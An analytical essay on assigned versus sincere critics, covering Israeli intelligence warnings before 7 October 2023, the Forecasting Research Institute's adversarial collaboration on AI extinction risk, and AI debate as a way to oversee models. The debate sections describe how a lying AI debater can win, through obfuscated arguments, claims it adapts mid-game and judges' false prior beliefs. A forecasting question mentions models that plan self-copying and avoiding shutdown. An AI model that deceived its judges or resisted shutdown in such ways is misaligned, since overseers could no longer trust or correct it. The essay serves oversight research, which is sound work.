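On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which ruled Gaza, broke through the border into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet.

The head of the Control Department had argued otherwise, according to a letter he wrote that December, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he sent notes to decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case at an annual strategy meeting on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence the next day.

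He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its position was worsening. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

Hindsight can make this warning seem more specific than it was. The letter as reported mentions neither a date nor an invasion, and a "confrontation" could have meant another round of rocket fire. The officer also wrote the letter two months after the attack, when he had good reason to stress the parts that had come true. A reader would need the original notes to see how likely he thought a confrontation was and how soon he expected it.

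The other accounts don't fully agree with the letter. Kuperwasser writes that it isn't known whether the department disagreed with the analysts about Gaza, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. Bar-Joseph writes that, as far as is known, nobody of middle or senior rank challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. The Cipher Brief accepts that the officer wrote two warnings and that senior officials ignored them. The officer is unlikely to have invented notes that so many people had supposedly received, but they evidently had so little effect that two specialists could miss them.

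A sincere critic, Sergeant "V" of the signals unit 8200, had better evidence. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, named it Jericho Wall, and had an updated version by 2022. V warned that Hamas was preparing to carry it out. In an email from late September or early October, quoted by the American research institute IDA, she wrote that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

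V's warning was more specific than the department head's and closer to what happened. But she had sent it only to a small circle and had not used the "different opinion" procedure, which Kuperwasser thinks would have taken it to senior officers and obliged them to respond. Her evidence might have convinced the decision-makers whom the department head, as the assigned critic, could reach. The case gives some support to the idea that people who come to disagree through their own work find more specific flaws, but V was also probably watching Hamas's training more closely than the department's staff were.

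Even Yaron Finkelman, the general who headed Southern Command and was in charge of the Gaza border, seems to have had doubts. Two weeks before the attack, he asked military intelligence to re-examine its view of Hamas. Military intelligence gave the task to the head of its own Palestinian desk rather than to the Control Department, and the desk head saw no reason to change the assessment.

### What the inquiries have settled

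According to the Center for Israel Education (2025), the partial findings the army released in February 2025 included a lack of critical internal review, missed warning signs and too much reliance on technology. Bar-Joseph quotes the army's conclusion that criticism, doubt and argument were missing from the research culture. He told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people inside military intelligence had given warnings in 1973, while most of the directorate was wrong in 2023.

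Later reviews have found fault with the inquiries. A committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman presented its findings in November 2025 (Lappin, *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*), and Bob's *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* reports that five of the inquiries need redoing. The army then opened a separate investigation into its handling of Jericho Wall. That investigation was still under way in July 2026, when its head, Roni Numa, spoke about it in public (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026).

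In September 2026 the Israeli army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). He maintains that the army is punishing him for much wider failures, according to court files that Ganot (2026) describes in *'Targeted killing'*. On the third anniversary of the October 7 attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, the body that could question both soldiers and ministers (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

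Taking the critics more seriously might not have prevented the attack. Bar-Joseph considers 2023 mainly a failure to collect information, because Israel lacked good enough human sources in Gaza and never learned of the decision to go ahead with the plan. Even if the prime minister had fully believed the September notes, he would not have known when to expect an attack. But the army could have kept more troops on the border without knowing the date.

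### Why readers discount a permanent critic

Kuperwasser says the department declined because its readers knew that it did not necessarily hold the opposing view it presented. That fits Nemeth's laboratory finding that listeners get less from a devil's advocate than from an apparently sincere dissenter. But it can also be rational to discount a critic who may not believe the argument.

Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 2%. A devil's advocate whose job is to contradict a reassuring assessment warns of an attack in 90% of quiet months and in every month when one is coming. After such a warning, the chance of an attack is still only 2.2%. A colleague who speaks up only when worried warns in 5% of quiet months and in half of the months when an attack is coming. That colleague misses half the attacks, but after a warning from them, the chance of an attack is 17%.

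So a devil's advocate can flag every mistaken assessment and still tell the reader almost nothing by the mere fact of objecting. The reader can still check the reasons for the objection, whoever wrote them. But readers who have learned to ignore the warnings may stop reading the reasons too.

One remedy would be for the department to add its own honest estimate to each assigned argument. Kuperwasser illustrates how even a low estimate could matter. He suggests that on the night of the attack, an analyst could have put the chance that Hamas was preparing a limited ground operation at 30%, and the chance that such an operation was imminent at another 30%. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance of an attack within hours, which would have been reason enough to wake the troops, but nobody said this. Kuperwasser chose the numbers afterwards, so they don't show what a careful analyst would have concluded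 at the time.

The department's readers also had no duty to reply, so an Israeli general could set the September notes aside. The Church's promoter of the faith, by contrast, could hold up a case until its supporters answered him. Requiring an answer to every objection would create too much paperwork for the analysts, because the department's job is to produce many objections. An army could instead let its devil's advocate demand a written reply three or four times a year. The critic would then have a reason to save those demands for cases that seemed seriously worrying, and readers would know that when they received one.

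Having more organisations check the same question did not help Israel much. Israel had also learned from 1973 to let several bodies make their own assessments, and by 2023 at least five shared responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza. Kuperwasser writes that they used similar information and methods, and all of them were wrong.

### Experiments with intelligence analysts

The Cipher Brief concludes that agencies should stop depending on "lone designated contrarians" and train all their analysts in structured techniques. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts weigh several explanations and so in effect act as their own devil's advocates. Otzipka and Volbert tried this method on psychologists without success.

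Israeli analysts did sometimes use the method, but listing hypotheses helps little if the analysts have already rejected the true one. According to Kuperwasser, they ruled out a large ground attack from Gaza even though they had the plan for one and had seen Hamas rehearse it.

There seem to be no controlled experiments in which working intelligence analysts faced a devil's advocate. In 2018, however, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested another method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, on analysts. One group, newly trained in the method, used it to judge how probable several explanations were. A second group from the same intake worked however they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly further from the correct answers.

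Adjusting the analysts' answers mathematically did help. Many analysts had given probabilities that did not add up to 100%. When the researchers corrected this and then averaged different analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so it would have done little for the five Israeli agencies, which all made the same mistake.

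## Believers and sceptics of AI risk working through their disagreement

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree have to say what would change their minds before they see the evidence, which the lieutenant colonel who dismissed Sergeant V's warning never had to do. The opponents design a test that both consider fair, agree in advance which results would count for which side, and publish the findings together. A neutral arbiter can help them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended the method for scientific disputes. According to Wikipedia's *Adversarial collaboration*, the aim is to reduce the influence of each side's biases.

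The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, a question no experiment can settle today. The project measured how much sincere critics changed each other's beliefs. It could not measure recall or precision, because nobody yet knows which side's arguments are wrong.

### Eleven people from each side

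In 2022 FRI ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, and neither changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other for long enough, or that nobody had made the case for concern well.

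FRI responded with a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to put it above 10%. To find the concerned group, they started with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and then looked more widely. Like the organisers of Team B, they picked people for their views, but from both sides. They also looked for collaborative people, so the results may not apply to more stubborn opponents.

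The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative.

FRI paid the participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk and could question experts from organisations such as DeepMind. The sceptics therefore probably heard more of the case for concern than the concerned group heard of the case against it.

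### How far the forecasts moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Raised their forecast | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |
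| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |

(One more sceptic's number rose only because of a typing error in the first forecast.)

Even the concerned group's modest fall had little to do with the sceptics. Six people lowered their forecasts, by a total of 55 percentage points, and 38 of those points came from three people who cited the response of governments or the public to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to take the risk seriously. Only one of the six directly credited the project's discussions, and that participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone.

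The study had no comparison group of people who spent the same eight weeks reading the news and thinking alone, so we can't tell how much of even this small movement the collaboration caused.

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an ideal crux with two imaginary people. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction, and Bob thinks it is 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will nearly agree about extinction either way.

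The project found nothing close to this. Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and an hour on each of four questions. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about the main question if it happened. FRI then weighted the change in belief by the probability of the event, so an event that would change someone's belief a lot could still score low if it was very unlikely.

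The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant put the chance of this at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%.

Even this question would settle little between two participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. When the two outcomes are weighted by how likely the pair thought they were, the gap of about 23 percentage points would shrink by about one.

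Apart from the METR question, the cruxes that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other. The most informative 2030 question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers said it would not affect their forecasts.

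Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation for this than tribal loyalty. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. Either way, the result suggests that a convert from the reader's own side would be a more persuasive critic than a lifelong opponent.

Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast if the US economy grew by 4% a year, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before deploying them.

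### How well each side could state the other's case

At the end, the participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and their lists mostly matched. Concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought it would be hard to kill everyone, that many things would have to go wrong at once, and that the case for concern was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought progress was fast, that nobody knew how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals people intended, and that competition would make developers careless.

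A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out the group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go *right*. This important omission is odd because the sceptics had made the mirror image of the argument themselves.

FRI's own staff judged how well the lists matched. A stricter test would be to mix genuine summaries with the opponents' imitations and check whether either group could pick out the imitations. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, the participants had spent dozens of hours in discussion, so ignorance of the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

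### Why they stayed apart

Some of the lack of movement follows from arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The year 2030 is a long way from 2100, so even a surprising answer in 2030 would leave a lot unknown. FRI may also have missed better questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues also think that the two groups reason differently about unfamiliar events. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group thought AI would be too different from earlier technologies for history to be much of a guide. Both groups reasoned that an outcome is unlikely if it requires many steps. For example, an outcome that requires five independent steps, each with an even chance of happening, has a probability of about 3%. But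 the sceptics thought extinction required many steps, while the concerned group thought survival did, so they reached opposite conclusions.

They disagreed less about broader harms over a longer period. A survey asked when AI might cause extinction, halve the world's population or make the typical person's life very bad. These are the median answers:

| | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 | Not in the next 1,000 years |
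|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 60% |
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 70% |

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The groups mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming, but disagreed about how soon it would become powerful enough to be dangerous and what it would then do. They still disagreed when the question allowed for survivors. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

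### What has happened since

FRI has since checked some of the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 169 participants and 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI developments that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. By July 2026, two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

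A mathematical result also seems to have settled one of the 2023 cruxes four years early. The crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI agents had found in 88 hours. Under the question's terms, a panel at Open Philanthropy makes the formal decision.

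The sceptics forecast this question more accurately, with a median of 20% against the concerned group's 10%. But neither group expected the answer to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much. The median concerned participant expected to put that risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. For the median sceptic, the figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

Another crux was whether an AI system would be more accurate than a typical superforecaster in 2030. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics put it at 19%. As of May 2026, the best human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were still beating individual bots, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

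As more of the 2030 questions resolve, FRI hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about long-term risks, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If one side clearly forecasts better, that would be some reason to trust its forecast for 2100, but a weak one, because someone can predict AI's abilities well and still be wrong about what AI will do with them.

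### Was it a failure?

The small updates could mean that adversarial collaboration doesn't work, or that one side's arguments are bad. A commenter in the same forum discussion took the second view, writing that when a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against the argument. The superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in the risk being real.

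This is a reasonable point, but FRI's later results weaken it. The superforecasters' record gives them less authority on this subject if they were no more accurate than the experts overall and worse at predicting AI progress. The sceptics' arguments also did little to change the views of most of the concerned group, so the same reasoning counts against those arguments.

Small changes of mind seem to be normal in adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried it. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought both theories had improved without either one winning.

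FRI's defenders can reply that the main value of the work is in finding the decisive questions, whether or not anyone changes their mind. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* argued for such a project partly because it would clarify where the two sides disagree. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger likewise said that FRI wanted to make people's starting beliefs explicit.

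By that standard, the project did well at locating the disagreement but poorly at finding questions to settle it. The best shared crux would close only about 5% of the gap, and the forecasts behind the cruxes were unreliable. For example, one question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When concerned participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, which was lower than their starting estimate of the risk.

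People may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public were paying more attention.

The discussions exposed a few errors, mostly in people's own reasoning. One sceptic said on a call that they had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that anyone who expects to raise a forecast should raise it now, and multiplied theirs by ten. Another had overlooked that a collapse before 2100 could count even if the last people died later. Neither correction came near to closing the gap between the groups.

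An assigned critic could probably have produced most of the sceptics' objections in much less than 80 hours. But an assigned critic may not hold the sceptics' belief, and so can't truthfully say what would change their mind about it. That is a good reason to use sincere critics when the aim is to understand a disagreement. FRI could now check how reliable the sincere critics' answers are by asking the same 22 people whether the Navier–Stokes solution changed their views as little as they predicted.

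## AI debate with assigned sides

Unlike adversarial collaboration, AI debate tries to do without people who really disagree. Two copies of the same AI model argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. The copies have had identical training, so neither starts with a conviction that the other lacks. A reward for winning is meant to keep each one looking for flaws, as disbelief does for a sincere critic. Nemeth's listeners benefited less from a dissenter who was playing a part, but in AI debate both sides are playing one, so the judge has no reason to discount one more than the other.

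Most experiments on debate measure how often the judge picks the right answer, not recall or precision.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way to train AI models on questions too hard for a human to check unaided. Their game has five steps:

1. Both models see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
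4. A human reads the exchange and decides which model said the most that was true and useful.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

Training repeats the game many times and adjusts the model to win more often. Afterwards, people can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the models choose their own sides and may even give the same answer. The researchers did not want to reward a model for defending an assigned falsehood. But in their own experiments they told one side to lie, and most later researchers have also assigned sides. This is a convenient test because if the honest side beats every liar, a model free to choose would do best by being honest.

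The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, and the opponent can refute it by finding one flaw. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

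The same method can settle questions that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose a model gives a count of the prime numbers below a trillion. It must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent identifies which. The model then splits that half, and so on. After about 40 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

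Irving's team described this power using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can quickly check one proposed answer can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short proofs. When perfect players debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Real models aren't perfect players, and Irving's team offered the result only as an analogy.

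Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small model that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs that saw the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though a win required beating all nine possible false digits. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest program won on 85.2% of the pictures.

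The lying program had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. When it could instead leave its claim open and adapt during the game, the honest program's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. Neither program could misreport a pixel, a protection that debates in ordinary language often lack.

### When honesty pays

A small example shows what the claim about lying requires. Suppose a question has a true and a false answer, and the winner of the debate gets 1 point and the loser −1. The case for the false answer has one flaw, which the honest debater finds with probability *q*. If the honest debater points it out, the judge picks the true answer 90% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees no flaw in either case and picks the true answer only 40% of the time, because the liar's case is more appealing.

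The honest side then wins with probability 0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.5*q*. If it finds the flaw 80% of the time, it wins 80% of the debates and averages +0.6 points. If it finds the flaw 10% of the time, it wins 45% and averages −0.1. Both sides average zero points when *q* is 20%.

Now let both debaters choose their answers, and suppose the judge is equally likely to pick either when they agree. These are the first debater's average points:

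| First debater argues for | Second debater argues for | Flaw found 80% of the time | Flaw found 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | True answer | 0 | 0 |
| True answer | False answer | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| False answer | True answer | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| False answer | False answer | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, each debater does better by telling the truth if the flaw is easy to find and by lying if it is hard to find, so both choose the same strategy. Each outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving's team hoped that both models would try to tell the truth in every equilibrium of the real game, but that holds only where the honest side wins more than half the time.

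A high average win rate for the honest side is therefore not enough. If the honest side wins 80% of debates on 80 questions and 45% on another 20, the judge is right 73% of the time overall, which would look like a success in an experiment with assigned sides. But a model that can recognise the 20 questions on which the honest side usually loses will learn to answer them falsely.

An advantage of using two copies of one model as debaters is that neither is strong enough to make false arguments that the other can't follow. But the copies also have the same blind spots, and no reward will make either one point out an error that neither recognises.

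### Consultancy and hidden texts

Researchers usually test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing between two answers.

This makes consultancy a weak baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) found it an especially weak way to reward truthful models, worse than a naive judge. A better test also measures how well the judge does alone.

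Early researchers also had difficulty testing whether a judge could supervise a more capable debater, because the AI models of the time were mostly less capable than people. Irving's team suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater intelligence. Later researchers did this with reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters had read the text, while the judge had to rely on their arguments and the passages they quoted. The quotations have to be genuine for this to work, like the pixels in the digit game.

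Parrish and colleagues tested debates about such questions in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A judge who hears one speech from each side may never learn how the debater arguing for the wrong answer would respond to the decisive objection.

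In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that judges who could not see the source text did better after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate had this advantage when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were copies of GPT-4, which suggests that assigning sides helps only if the debaters can argue well.

By 2024, AI debaters had improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had strong models debate texts that weaker models could not see, and the debates helped the weaker models judge more accurately. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further. This is encouraging, because persuasiveness could just as easily have given more help to the debaters arguing for wrong answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* reproduced the pattern.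 In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates, assigning them the wrong answer half the time.

The hidden text may explain much of this success. A judge who can't read the text learns something from every quotation, even if the argument around it is worthless. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate still beat assigned consultancy but had mixed results against a judge working alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which hiding the text from the judge almost guarantees. A useful comparison would be to give some judges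 the same quotations without the arguments.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

Irving's team worried that a liar might start from a false belief the judge already holds. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They had people with mainstream views and people with sceptical ones judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with help from either a single AI adviser or two on opposite sides.

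Judges were 4–10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained the most, up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims. Sceptical judges, who got more of the claims wrong at the start, also improved, but by only 4.7%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose obscure topics so that few people would know the answers. One was the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks that no such aircraft existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief of this kind. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater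 had three turns of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Random guessing could account for almost nine points of the debate group's 16-point rise in accuracy, because the group started below 50% and a debate that left everyone guessing would have brought it up to 50%. The consultancy group started slightly above 50%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates, too few for their final accuracy of 57.6% to be clearly better than chance. The experiment gives some evidence that debate can weaken a false belief, but not that it makes a layperson a reliable judge.

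Combining the votes of several judges helped more. Irving's team had suggested taking a majority vote, and when Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro's team also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% under the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% under the false one. But these beliefs were also assigned, and a model that follows instructions well might keep to a false belief just because it was told to.

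Rahman's AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas and 70.1% for the humans. The two studies suggest that one AI judge's results are a poor guide to another's, and that neither kind of AI judge can safely stand in for people.

### False arguments that nobody can pin down

A more basic problem arises when the honest debater knows that the other side is wrong but can't show where. Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, encountered it in debates between humans and described it in 2020 as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. She was part of a group studying how people without expertise could get correct answers from experts, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the group's work in late 2019.

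In her clearest example, a liar claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The liar divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but not which, and has to pick a range to challenge. The liar then divides that range into ten. If only one claim is false each time, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of following the false claim through six rounds.

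In the payoff example, *q* has fallen almost to zero, so a debater does better by lying. Sincerity wouldn't help, because the honest debater already disbelieves the conclusion, with good reason, and would keep losing however strongly it disbelieved it. The counting example avoided this problem only because the opponent could work out which half was wrong.

One solution is to require the first debater to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that under this requirement the side arguing for the right answer can always expect the larger reward, without needing unlimited computing power. But much of the appeal of debate was that nobody had to write everything out. A model that had written a program would need to document how and why every part works, in case the critic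 challenged it.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the critic's job instead. Their critic doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. One model, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The other, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
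3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge.
5. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains the size of the error and the estimator loses the same amount. If it was wrong, it pays the estimator.

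In each round, the prover can also earn a reward by correctly predicting any inconsistency between the estimator's new probabilities and its previous ones.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and labels 90% too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Labeling 90% too high also averages zero. The estimator has therefore kept the prover from gaining by a false argument, on average, without finding the flaw. If all ten subclaims were true and the prover could tell, it could label 90% too low and gain 0.1 every time.

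This makes the estimator more like an intelligence officer who attaches an honest probability to each warning than like a devil's advocate. It gets no reward for objecting to a claim that it should accept.

The weakness is that the estimator can reject some good arguments while making only small errors on the subclaims. If a true conclusion depends on all ten subclaims, the estimator can call it false and still give each subclaim a 90% probability, an error of only 0.1, because those probabilities are consistent with one of the ten being false.

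The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen's team measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For the ten-part argument, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

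An honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for an argument made of ten-part chains. Training needs more debates to pick up a smaller reward for honesty. Debate is poorly suited to long mathematical proofs because every step has to hold, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

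The theory also has practical gaps. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so real arguments would have to branch into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for building it requires the correct answers, which nobody has, so ordinary training would have to find one another way. Three of the co-authors also found an error in the original theorem's definition of stability and fixed it for a revised version in July 2026.

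Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views of how serious the problem of obfuscated arguments is. The original challenge was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but this protocol rejects both when they are unstable. Irving agreed and wanted more experiments with people. The estimator's mistakes are at least the safer kind, since it wrongly flags good arguments but does not let bad ones through.

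### Training a model by debate

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained for debate, but Kenton, Janzer and their colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one on competition-style mathematics problems with checkable answers. One copy of the model wrote a solution and a second copy criticised it. A weaker model then judged eight times whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained from every rejection, even when the solution was correct, which made it an assigned critic regardless of its instructions.

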